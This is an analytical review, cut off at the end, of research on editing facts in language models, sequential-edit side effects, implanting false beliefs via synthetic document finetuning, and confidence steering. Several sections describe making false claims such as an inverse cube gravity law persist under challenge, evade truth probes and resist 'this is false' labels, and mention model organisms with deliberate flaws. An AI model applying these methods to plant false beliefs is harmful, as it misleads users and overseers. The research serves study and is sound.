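An edited fact can also lose probability when someone edits other facts later. In *CaseEdit* (2025), Reddy and Kuo taught a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 unusual facts about household objects, such as that a butter knife is for tightening screws. They tested each edit with a multiple-choice question that offered the old answer, the new answer and three unrelated ones. An even split would give each option a probability of 20%.

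| Method | Before editing | After 1 edit | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| MEMIT | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| ROME | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| MEND | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Even after a single edit, confidence in the new answer was 40% or less. After 100 edits, it was close to 20% with three of the methods. AlphaEdit retained the most confidence, which Reddy and Kuo attribute to the way it limits interference between edits.

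The usual test of edit success barely shows this decline. After 50 edits, the ROME-edited model chose the new answer 88% of the time. The table doesn't give the new answer's probability after 50 edits, but if it lay between the values for 10 and 100 edits, it was about 24%. Both figures can be right because, with five possible answers, one can rank first with only slightly more than 20%. With these figures, MCS would be about −0.64.

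These results are tentative. The table has no margins of error, and Reddy and Kuo report a locality score of zero for the unedited model, which is odd because nobody has changed its answers. It would be unwise to rely on the exact values, although the results for all four methods declined at every step.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that raising the probability of each new fact too far makes a model worse at recalling the facts from earlier edits. Their early stopping rule, which leaves each new fact with a lower probability at first, helped the model retain more of them. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 8B, the overall success rate was 88.4% with the rule and 72.7% without it. Someone who had set a model's credence in a fact to 70% would still need to measure it again after later edits. They would also need to check unedited facts, since *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's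 ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports effects on those too.

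## How a thousand edits change confidence in other facts

Many deployed language models answer questions using documents that a search system retrieves and adds to the prompt. When a document contradicts what the model learned in training, the answer depends on how confident the model is in the fact and how much weight it gives the document. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability*, tested whether a long series of edits changes this balance for facts that none of the edits were about. Hasegawa and colleagues had studied only confidence in the edited facts, where they found underconfidence.

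### Memory against a passage

For each fact, Anand compares two answers. One is the answer the unedited model gives without any document (y_mem), and the other is a competitor (y_alt). With a passage c placed before the question q, the measurement is

M = log P(y_alt | q, c) − log P(y_mem | q, c).

Suppose a model's stored answer for the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the passage names Sydney. If the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.08 and Canberra 0.60, M is log(0.08/0.60), about −2.0. M is negative when the stored answer is more probable and positive when the competing answer is. Anand reverses the sign for passages that agree with the stored answer, so that a positive M always means the passage's answer is more probable.

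Each fact comes with four passages. One agrees with the model's memory. The other three assert the competing answer, one as a genuine update, one as a false claim stated plainly, and one as a false claim presented with authority it doesn't have. A model should accept the genuine update and reject the two false claims, but it can tell them apart only by their wording.

The average margin can stay the same even when individual margins change a lot. For example, if two facts have margins of −14 and +6 before editing, the model strongly favours the first and rejects the second. If the margins become −6 and −2, the average is still −4, but the model now treats the two facts almost alike. In a pilot with 1,000 edits, the average margin on plain false claims moved by −2.70 and the median by −6.06, while the standard deviation fell from 12.08 to 5.56. The average moved less than the median because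 a few large shifts towards the passage partly offset many shifts away from it.

### Why the order of the margins matters

A smaller spread is not necessarily harmful. If editing had halved every margin, a system that relied on the model could compensate by halving its threshold for trusting an answer. Anand therefore also uses a risk-coverage curve to measure whether decisions with larger margins are still more likely to be correct. Anand ranks the decisions by the size of their margins, ignoring the sign, and keeps the top part of the ranking. Coverage is the share of decisions kept, and risk is the error rate among them.

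Suppose four decisions have margins of size 8, 6, 3 and 1, and only the last is wrong. Editing might halve all four margins, or raise the wrong decision's margin from 1 to 9.

| Decisions kept | Risk before editing | Risk with margins halved | Risk with the wrong decision on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Top 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Top 3 | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| All 4 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
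| Area under the curve | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

The area under the curve is the average of the risks (*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, 2021). Halving the margins doesn't change the ranking, so the area stays the same. Moving the wrong decision to the top of the ranking raises the area sharply, even though the model makes no more mistakes. If the ranking were random, the expected risk would be 25% at every level, and the area would be 0.25.

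The area grows when the model makes more mistakes, even if it is less confident in every mistake than in any correct answer. Anand is therefore not quite right that the area changes only when editing alters which facts the model is confident about. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) corrects for this by subtracting the smallest area possible at the given error rate. Anand doesn't report this correction.

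Adding the same amount to every margin can also change the area. If two false passages produce margins of −6 and −1, the model rejects both. Adding 4 gives −2 and +3, so the model now accepts the second passage, and its mistake has a larger absolute margin than its correct answer. A general shift towards the passage could therefore look like a loss of discrimination, even though the two margins are still 5 apart.

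### The main comparison

Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on 174 facts about other subjects. The unedited model had recalled all of these confidently and correctly under three prompt templates. The editing methods were MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two versions of LoRA, one "gentle" and one aggressive.

To distinguish the effects of editing from those of disturbing the weights in general, Anand also added random noise to the same layers. One control used noise as large as the edits in each layer, and the others used five increasing levels of noise. The table includes the matched noise and the highest of the five levels. MMLU is a general-knowledge exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 0.25.

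| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread (unedited = 1) | Rise in area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Noise of matched size | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Most severe noise | 0.3725 | 25.97 | not given | 0.088 |
| Gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 0.6100 | 39.23 | 0.46 | 0.124 |
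| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 30.70 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

The gentle LoRA reduced the spread of margins on plain false claims by 36% and raised the area about twenty times as much as matched noise did. Neither the MMLU score nor the usual measure of calibration revealed this change. The MMLU score stayed the same, and expected calibration error, which Anand reports alongside it, rose only from 0.296 to 0.299.

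Anand also reports that the error rate on the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, but doesn't say which editor produced these figures. Overall error rose by only about four percentage points, roughly a third as much. With a random ranking, four points of extra error would add 0.04 to the area. The gentle LoRA's area rose by 0.107, so if the figures come from that editor, extra mistakes alone probably don't explain the rise.

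### How far the controls go

Anand prefers the gentle LoRA as an example, but MEMIT is stronger evidence. The gentle LoRA nearly tripled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The typical probability of the next token fell from about 10% to 3.5%, so the edits did considerable damage that didn't show up in the MMLU scores. Those scores are all multiples of 0.0025, which suggests a test of 400 questions, and equal scores on a test that size don't rule out a small loss of ability.

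Random noise that produced a similar perplexity raised the area by 0.088, not far below the gentle LoRA's 0.107. Anand points out that the noise also ruined the MMLU score, whereas the LoRA did not. But if perplexity is the better measure of damage, general damage would explain most of the gentle LoRA's effect.

MEMIT raised perplexity only to 11.49. Anand compared it with noise that did slightly more harm on both measures (MMLU 0.565, perplexity 12.44). On plain false claims, the relative spread was 0.37 lower with MEMIT than with this noise (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.45). The noise moved the median margin almost as far towards the passage as MEMIT did (+1.25 against +1.69), so a general shift towards the passage doesn't explain the loss of spread. The gentle LoRA moved the median in the opposite direction (−8.47), and no control matches a shift of that size.

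As another control, Anand trained the model on shuffled answers, so that each edited subject received an answer meant for a different one. After 100 edits, the aggressive LoRA reduced the spread to 49% of its original size with the right answers and 45% with shuffled ones. Anand concluded that this effect came from fine-tuning itself, regardless of the facts being taught, and set it aside. But the list of tested models includes no shuffled version of the gentle LoRA, so its effect might have the same cause.

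MEMIT changes weights in five layers, and Anand applied different combinations of these saved changes to the original model. Applying all five reduced the spread to 62% of its original size, applying four reduced it to between 79% and 85%, and applying only one left it between 97% and 103%. The effect therefore depends on the changes acting together. However, one layer's share of each edit may be too small to install many of the new facts, and Anand doesn't report edit success for these partial versions. It is therefore unclear whether the spread shrinks because the model has absorbed the new facts or as a side effect of the weight changes.

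The size of the effect is also uncertain. For the gentle LoRA, Anand reports only one run on Qwen. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, making the same 1,000 edits in three different orders raised the area by 0.090, 0.149 and 0.047. All three rises are more than ten times the largest rise with matched noise, so the direction seems reliable, but the amount varied threefold when only the order of the edits changed. The preprint has a single author and has not been peer reviewed, so an independent replication would be valuable.

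AlphaEdit's result is weak evidence about confidence because the edited model's MMLU score fell almost to the level of guessing. The collapse depended on the order of the edits and on how many Anand made at once. Another order gave an MMLU score of 0.5175, and batches of 200 gave 0.5750. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, found that AlphaEdit remained stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000, so a collapse at 1,000 isn't typical. Edit success stayed at 100% even in Anand's collapsed models, so high success scores in other papers don't rule out a similar collapse.

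### Following the wrong document

Anand also checked whether the margins predict what happens when a model writes its own answers from retrieved documents. Each tested fact had a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one, stored among 600 irrelevant documents. A search system retrieved three documents per question, and every version of the model received the same three.

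The unedited model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 47.1% with the gentle LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT, and the edited models followed a misleading document on most questions. Across five versions of the model, a larger rise in the area was associated with lower accuracy. The search returned all three competing documents every time, so two of them were always wrong. Ordinary search results would usually conflict less, so the loss might be smaller.

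The margins were less useful for individual facts. With the gentle LoRA, the margin after editing predicted which answers would fail (AUROC 0.701) better than the model's confidence before editing did (0.523). With MEMIT, the margin was barely better than guessing (0.513), and confidence before editing was a better predictor (0.603). A developer could use the test to compare edited models, but not to decide which of a MEMIT-edited model's answers to distrust.

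### Why a change to one fact reaches others

An explanation for these side effects comes from Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, a peer-reviewed paper that concentrates on single edits. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all choose a weight change by least squares, which means that they minimise a sum of squared errors. In a simplified version of ROME's formula, the change for one fact is

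Δ = d kᵀ / (k·k),

where k is the key for the edited subject and d is the change needed in the layer's output. For a different activation z, the same weight change shifts the output by

Δz = d × (k·z) / (k·k).

If the last fraction is 0.2 for another fact, the layer's output for that fact shifts by a fifth of the change intended for the edited fact. The output is unchanged only if z is perpendicular to k. ROME adjusts the direction of its change to reduce the effect on common activations, but no direction can be perpendicular to all of them if they span the whole space.

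Gu and colleagues tried to prevent interference by penalizing overlap between the edit and activations from prompts about five other entities. A heavier penalty slowed ROME's search, and above a weight of 0.05 the search didn't finish within 1,000 steps. They conclude that editing and preservation inherently conflict. But activations from prompts about five entities can't span a space with more than 10,000 dimensions, so some directions should avoid them all. The failure may have more to do with how ROME computes the edit's direction than with geometry.

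AlphaEdit is meant to solve this problem by restricting the weight change to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. Gu and colleagues concluded that only 10 to 43 directions were free for editing in layers with 14,336 dimensions. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for Llama 3 8B, where AlphaEdit blocks only a few dozen directions and leaves the rest open. The numbers are so similar that both may come from the same matrix, with the same small set of directions interpreted as free in one paper and blocked in the other.

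Yang and colleagues' interpretation better fits AlphaEdit's high success rate, since a method with only ten free directions could hardly store anything. When they turned the restriction off, the scores for edit success, paraphrases and locality barely changed. They attribute most of AlphaEdit's protection to its penalty on large weight changes. Blocking more directions improved locality but made the edits less successful, because storing the new facts required some of the blocked directions.

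Small disturbances can also build up over many edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) followed AlphaEdit through 10,000 edits to Llama 3. The most important directions in the edited weights gradually rotated until they barely resembled the originals, and the model's general abilities collapsed over the same period.

### Measuring uncertainty by rewording the question

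Gu and colleagues illustrate the hidden damage with an edit that made a model say the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams. Before the edit, the model correctly said that his teammate Steph Curry had played only for the Golden State Warriors. Afterwards, it claimed that Curry had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors. The locality score was still perfect. Such scores typically depend on the first token of the answer, so a model can start correctly and then make an error without lowering its score.

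Their alternative is to ask each question in six wordings, sample five answers to each, and convert every answer into a vector that represents its meaning. They calculate how far the answers to one wording lie from their centre, and how far the centres for different wordings lie from each other. Total uncertainty U is the average of these two distances, and the result they report is its relative growth,

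(U after − U before) / U before.

If the two distances were 0.4 and 0.2 before an edit and 0.45 and 0.39 after it, U would rise by 40%, from 0.30 to 0.42.

Uncertainty grew in every tested combination of editor, model and dataset. It grew by 12% to 86% for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit across three models and three datasets, and by 16% to 87% for four other editors on Llama 3 8B.

One of those four, IKE, leaves the weights unchanged. Uncertainty grew by 40%, 79% and 16% on the three datasets with IKE, compared with 44%, 58% and 47% with ROME on the same model. Interference between weights can't have caused the growth with IKE, so it may not be the only cause with ROME. Gu and colleagues also have no control like Anand's matched noise, which could show how much uncertainty would grow after any disturbance of similar size.

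Some of their questions concern the edited fact itself, so growing uncertainty about those answers is not evidence of harm to other facts. For two of the datasets, they asked Llama 2 about something else it had said about the subject. In one case, the edit concerned the siblings of Basil Hamilton, but the test question asked who plays him in a television series, because the model had described him as a fictional CIA officer. If the model had invented that description, becoming less consistent about it would do little harm. The wording of the questions also varies widely. The most extreme version of a question about who made the album *Call the Doctor* asks for its "sonic architect", which could confuse a model that knows the answer.

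To check that the uncertainty measure reflects real problems, two experts scored answers to 20 edited questions and related questions from 0 to 5. The average score fell by 0.43 with AlphaEdit, 0.68 with MEMIT and 0.60 with ROME, while uncertainty grew by 35%, 43% and 54% respectively. Uncertainty therefore grew most with ROME, although the score fell most with MEMIT.

### Is the original confidence gone?

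Both Anand and Gu and colleagues found changes that edit success and locality scores can miss. Anand's MEMIT result is the better evidence that making many edits disturbs the model's relative confidence in facts the edits don't mention. Given the least-squares formula, even one edit could plausibly cause such a disturbance, although the uncertainty scores don't isolate it. None of this shows that editing erases information about the original confidence from the model.

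Some evidence suggests that information can survive later changes to a model's weights. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned facts in a sequence of separate updates. After twenty later updates, an earlier fact was still detectable in the probabilities the model gave to possible answers, even when its actual answer was wrong. The paper also cites work in which masking fewer than 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of ROME and MEMIT edits. But a model that retains some trace of the right answer can still lose the difference between being 60% and 95% sure of it.

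Probes could help settle the question. A researcher could train one on the unedited model to predict which of its answers are right, then apply it to the same questions after a thousand edits. If the probe still worked but the model's margins had become unreliable, the model would still hold the information in its original form but fail to use it. If the old probe failed but a newly trained one worked, editing would have changed how the model stores the information. If both failed, there would be reason to think the information was gone, although a better probe might still find it.

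## Implanting beliefs with synthetic documents

ROME and similar methods adjust a model's weights until it completes one sentence with a new answer. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) instead trains the model on thousands of generated documents that treat a claim as true. The model learns the claim by predicting text, much as it learned everything else. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes how alignment researchers use SDF to build "model organisms" (models with deliberate flaws) and to give models background knowledge about their own training.

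### From one claim to forty thousand documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, adapted a procedure that Wang and colleagues had published on Anthropic's alignment blog earlier that year. It begins with a "universe context", several paragraphs that describe a world where the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. One of their false claims is that the standard temperature for baking a cake is 450°F (the real figure is 350°F). The context can settle some questions that a bare triple leaves open, such as whether a year is still the same length if gravity follows an inverse cube law.

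A language model then lists types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, proposes specific documents of each type, writes them and revises them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) started from 11 key facts and generated 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. It then generated between one and ten documents from each idea.

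For each claim, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put a fixed marker at the start of every synthetic document and excluded it from the loss. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the claim where it didn't belong. One model that had learned a false story about a drug for ALS, a neurological disease, mentioned the drug when someone asked about careers in health policy.

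Belief in a claim typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though more documents helped with the least plausible claims. Training on 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context worked about as well as training on varied documents when the model was asked about the claim directly, but the model applied the claim less often in indirectly related tasks.

### Three measures of belief depth

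Slocum and colleagues define *belief depth* as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They tested 24 false claims, divided into four groups by plausibility.

| Group | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data, which ends earlier |
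| Before cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports in the training data |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers compared SDF with prompting and weight editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they broke each universe context into single-sentence facts that AlphaEdit could handle.

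*Generality* is whether the model uses the claim in related reasoning. For the cake claim, the tests included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the truth. Prompting and SDF both did well, except on egregious claims in the practical tasks, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. The comparison disadvantages AlphaEdit because it links a short subject to a short object, and clauses from a long narrative fit that format badly. Slocum and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they gave it more rewordings of each fact.

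*Robustness* is whether the belief survives scrutiny. The researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find errors in a text that agreed with the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim for four turns. Prompting and AlphaEdit did poorly on these tests, but SDF held up for most claims. One false claim was that Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 by 52% to 48%, when they had rejected it. After the warning about finetuning, the prompted model gave the true result, but the SDF model repeated the false one.

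Slocum and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and found that longer reasoning did not consistently reduce its belief in the implanted claims. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

The debate in the Kansas case is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it may seem, because Claude never gave the real result or cited a source. It argued that such a narrow victory could hardly have had such immediate legal effects, which is a poor reason to abandon a well-supported belief. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the edited model's belief in the false claims fell substantially. But for most groups, the unedited model was about as easily swayed by search results that supported the false claims. Both models seem to defer to whatever authoritative text is in the prompt.

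*Similarity to genuine knowledge* is whether probes classify the implanted claim like a true one. Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false statements, then measured how often it classified the implanted statement as true and the real fact as false. SDF and prompting both scored highly on most claims, though not on the egregious ones. The prompted models gave up their claims easily, so a "true" classification from a probe evidently doesn't guarantee a robust belief.

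A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B, in which the researchers had implanted 20 false and 20 true facts. They added 20 facts they hadn't implanted, trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to separate true from false, and tested it on the remaining topic. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events, so this method couldn't distinguish the most plausible false claims from genuine knowledge.

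### Why some claims stay brittle

The model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A likely reason is that the synthetic documents add a claim without removing the knowledge that conflicts with it. Much of what a model knows about astronomy depends on the inverse square law. For instance, the planets' nearly circular orbits wouldn't be stable under an inverse cube law. The model may recall only the new law when solving a physics problem, but also recall the facts that contradict it when asked to find errors. The false claim about the Kansas vote has fewer consequences that conflict with what the model knows.

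Slocum and colleagues didn't test this mechanism, but they did measure the probability that the model gave to the false option in two-way multiple-choice questions before training. This probability predicted how well SDF would work, with an R² near 0.6 on most tests.

Bayes' rule would produce a similar pattern if every set of documents multiplied the odds of its claim by the same factor. If that factor were 1,000, a claim that starts at 1% would rise to 91%, but one that starts at 0.001% would reach only 1%. The pattern doesn't show that the model was weighing evidence, though, since gradient descent may need more steps to overcome a stronger association.

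Detection by the stricter probe is also ambiguous. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe responded to features related to hypothetical scenarios and to how "normal" a text is. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have detected traces of the documents' wording rather than disbelief.

### A belief rate is not a credence

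In these experiments, the judge labels each answer as closer to the false claim, closer to the truth, or ambiguous. Slocum and colleagues discard the ambiguous answers, and the "belief rate" is the share of the remaining answers that are closer to the false claim. If 60 answers out of 100 support the false claim, 20 support the truth and 20 are ambiguous, the rate is 60/80, or 75%.

This procedure discards much of the evidence about intermediate credence. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reuses the judge's instructions, which define an answer as ambiguous if it is vague or substantially supports both sides. If an undecided model said cakes might need either 350°F or 450°F, its answer would be excluded from the calculation. A model with 60% credence in 450°F that said "probably 450°F" every time could have a belief rate of 100%.

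A rate of 70% can also come from a model that always answers with high confidence, if it gives 450°F in seven contexts and 350°F in three others. The inverse cube model behaved somewhat like this, since its answer depended on the task. A belief rate therefore combines how strongly a model favours a claim with how much its answer varies between contexts, and a single percentage can't separate the two. The robustness tests bear on how stable a belief is, but they have a similar limit because they record only which claim the model ends up favouring.

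Slocum and colleagues could easily have added a graded measurement, since they had already used the model's probabilities on multiple-choice options to measure its prior. Repeating this after training would show whether a claim had gone from 1% to 60% or to 99%, at least in token probability.

### Do credible sources produce stronger beliefs?

Slocum and colleagues found that SDF produced about the same level of belief regardless of how credible the documents' sources were. They had Claude make small revisions to their finished documents to create three versions. One attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, another used believable but fictional ones, and the third removed all affiliations and other signs of credibility. If SDF changed credences as evidence should, the first version would have produced stronger beliefs than the third.

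A fourth version of the documents replaced technical language with everyday wording, which lowered belief on some tests. Belief fell most clearly when the model had to choose between full accounts of the true and false worlds, both written in technical language. Slocum and colleagues caution that these revisions were less precise than changing names and often made the documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

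Other changes to the documents mattered much more. The researchers started with poor documents, some with unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and asked Claude to improve one quality at a time. Making the documents agree with the universe context or state the claim more directly increased belief substantially, while making them more realistic had much less effect. When asked, the unedited Llama model rated many of the finished documents as obviously synthetic, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

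The large number of documents may have hidden an effect of source credibility. Suppose a claim starts at 1%, each document from a good source multiplies its odds by 1.1, and each document from a weak source multiplies them by 1.01. If the documents were independent, 100 from the good source would raise the claim to 99%, while 100 from the weak source would raise it only to about 3%. After 40,000 documents from either source, the claim would be practically certain. The experiment would be more informative with a few hundred documents, or with sources known to be unreliable rather than merely anonymous. However, the documents in these experiments are not independent, because they all elaborate one universe context, so together they amount to little more than a single piece of evidence.

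Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that models can learn to treat sources differently. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on facts about famous people, with each name replaced by a random string. Some training items were definitions, such as a statement that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Others were questions and answers about the same string, such as "What did xyz do?" and "Queen". Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag, the reliable one, always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the other, the unreliable one, never did.

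In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions without any questions, so only the tags indicated which definitions to trust. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new strings more accurately if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew with the tag's past reliability. This is close to how evidence should work. A report from a source that has been right 90% of the time should count for more than one from a source that has been right 60% of the time.

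However, the model's behaviour doesn't quite amount to trust. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, and they couldn't explain why. They measured how often the answers were correct, which shows how many definitions the model absorbed but not how strongly it believed each one.

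The two studies' results may differ because the source was useful for prediction in only one of them. In Pythia's first stage of training, the tag helped predict the answers to other questions. In the synthetic documents, every source supported the same claim, so distinguishing a professor from an unnamed writer would not have improved the model's predictions. One could test this explanation by first training a model on several sources with different track records, then attributing synthetic documents to those sources.

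### Documents that deny their own claim

Saturation can't explain why a model would believe documents labelled as false, because even many such documents give no reason to believe the claim. Slocum and colleagues added a warning to the start of every document, saying that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. These warnings reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models readily noticed the warnings and recognised the contents as false, but they evidently didn't apply that judgement while learning from them.

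*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) found much the same with Qwen3-8B. One set of about 10,000 documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Penman trained one version of the model on the plain documents and another on documents with strong statements that the text was fictional placed before and after it. Each version identified the claim as fictional in only 22% of its answers. Across four sets of documents, the averages were 15% with the plain documents and 9% with the labelled ones, so the labels didn't help overall.

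The training objective may explain this. A model can predict "450°F" in a document labelled false either by coming to believe the figure or by learning that documents with this label contain it. Both solutions fit the training text equally well, so the loss does not favour learning to predict the figure without believing it.

Slocum and colleagues did block the belief by changing the role the model played during training. They replaced the documents with chats in which a system prompt described the claim as false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer expressed the belief. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents was less effective.

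Penman instead changed how the model learns from each document. Like MEND, this method uses small networks to alter the gradient. Penman trained these networks to make the model answer as it would if a prompt had told it that the content was fictional. Models trained this way identified the content as fictional in 94% of answers about Sheeran and in 88% on average across the four sets. The method also worked with a label that attributed the documents to an AI safety test. A label such as "70% likely to be true" might work too, but Penman didn't try one.

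None of these experiments trained a model on documents that call a claim uncertain or improbable, and none aimed at an intermediate credence. Some pipelines even remove expressions of uncertainty. The one that Sutradhar and Roger used ends with an editing step that cuts hedging and any allusion to the true fact.

The training loss would allow an intermediate degree of belief. If 70% of otherwise identical documents gave the temperature as 450°F and 30% gave it as 350°F, a model would minimise its loss by assigning those answers probabilities of 70% and 30%. If all the documents instead contained the sentence "there is a 70% chance that the right temperature is 450°F", the model would learn to write that sentence. The first corpus would set a token probability and the second a stated confidence. Whether either would affect the model's decisions about ovens remains to be tested.

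### Facts supplied in the prompt

Ordinary SDF requires a separate training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. For their main model, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents covering 1,025 claims, most of them false, with each document preceded by its claim in the tag. They then put new claims in the tag and asked the model questions whose answers depended on them.

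The belief rate is the share of answers in which the model acts on a fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model scored low partly because it often cited the prompt. In a related test, it acted on 30% of the facts but did so without citing the prompt in only 8% of its answers. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the facts after similar training, but its belief rate stayed at or below 20% because it usually cited the prompt.

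Penalising citations makes sense if the aim is to imitate background knowledge. But it is a poor way to encourage well-founded credences, because a model that remembers where a claim came from can revise its belief if the source proves unreliable.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief in the model's activations. They decoded the activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". The original model produced many more of these when it read a false fact in the tag, while the trained model treated false facts much like true ones. This suggests that the trained model wasn't internally rejecting the facts, but the count doesn't measure how confident it was in them.

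One of their tests did use graded probabilities, and it revealed a side effect of ordinary SDF. They asked the models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was real, and compared the average probability of "real" for the two groups. Ordinary SDF reduced the difference between the groups, while the model trained with facts in its prompt kept most of it. So training on one false claim can disturb a model's confidence about unrelated things, much as a thousand ordinary edits did in Anand's experiments.

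The beliefs supplied in the prompt were weaker when the model was challenged. Sutradhar and Roger asked the model whether a fact was accurate, then told it that reliable sources contradicted the fact, and finally said they had checked authoritative references and it should correct itself. They ran this test eight times for each of 25 facts and counted a belief as held only if the model asserted the fact at the start and after both challenges. The trained model held the beliefs more often than the original model with the same prompt, but less often than models trained by SDF on the individual fact. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using facts without citing the prompt narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Beliefs in egregious claims and in claims about events after the training cutoff remained the weakest.

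Like the other robustness tests, this one records only the model's final position, and giving way isn't always a fault. In the challenges, the user says that good sources disagree with the fact, which is some evidence against it even though the user quotes none of them. A model whose only evidence for the fact was the prompt would often be right to back down.

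## Steering a model's internal confidence signal

Training a model on synthetic documents gives an editor little control over how strongly the model believes a claim. Steering at least lets researchers adjust the strength of the intervention. They add a vector to the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights, and can make the vector as long or short as they like.

To find a vector for confidence, they collect cases in which the model is confident and cases in which it isn't, then subtract one group's average activation from the other's:

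v = (average activation in high-confidence cases) − (average activation in low-confidence cases).

The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common, such as the format of the questions. It leaves confidence and anything else that differs between the groups, so the choice of cases matters. On a new question, the researchers replace the activation h at some layer with h + αv. A positive α should make the model more confident, and a negative α less confident. Three studies from March 2026 used this method, each with its own definition of confidence.

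### Steering the decision to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer a question. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

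They defined confidence as a margin, the probability of the model's best answer minus the probability of abstaining. They chose 25 questions with a large margin and 25 with a small one. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups didn't differ in accuracy. Even at full strength, the resulting vector was only 6% as long as a typical activation.

On 500 new questions, the unsteered model abstained about 28% of the time. Steering with the confidence vector at layers 30 to 40 raised this to 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting and lowered it to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting.

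The margin includes the probability of abstaining, though, so the vector could partly represent willingness to answer rather than confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues address this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstention to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

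This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the model always chose its most probable option and so abstained exactly when "abstain" was more probable than every answer. A shift of probability from abstention to the answers is therefore almost the same as the decision to answer, and it would account for much of the effect whatever the vector represented.

At the strongest low-confidence setting, the model answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the strongest high-confidence setting, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. Without the option to abstain, it had scored 55.1% on the larger set these questions came from. A model that abstained at random would also get about 55% of its answers right, so the steered model was only slightly better than chance at abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. The vector seems to have changed how likely the model was to answer,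 largely regardless of the question.

### A confidence signal stored beside the answer

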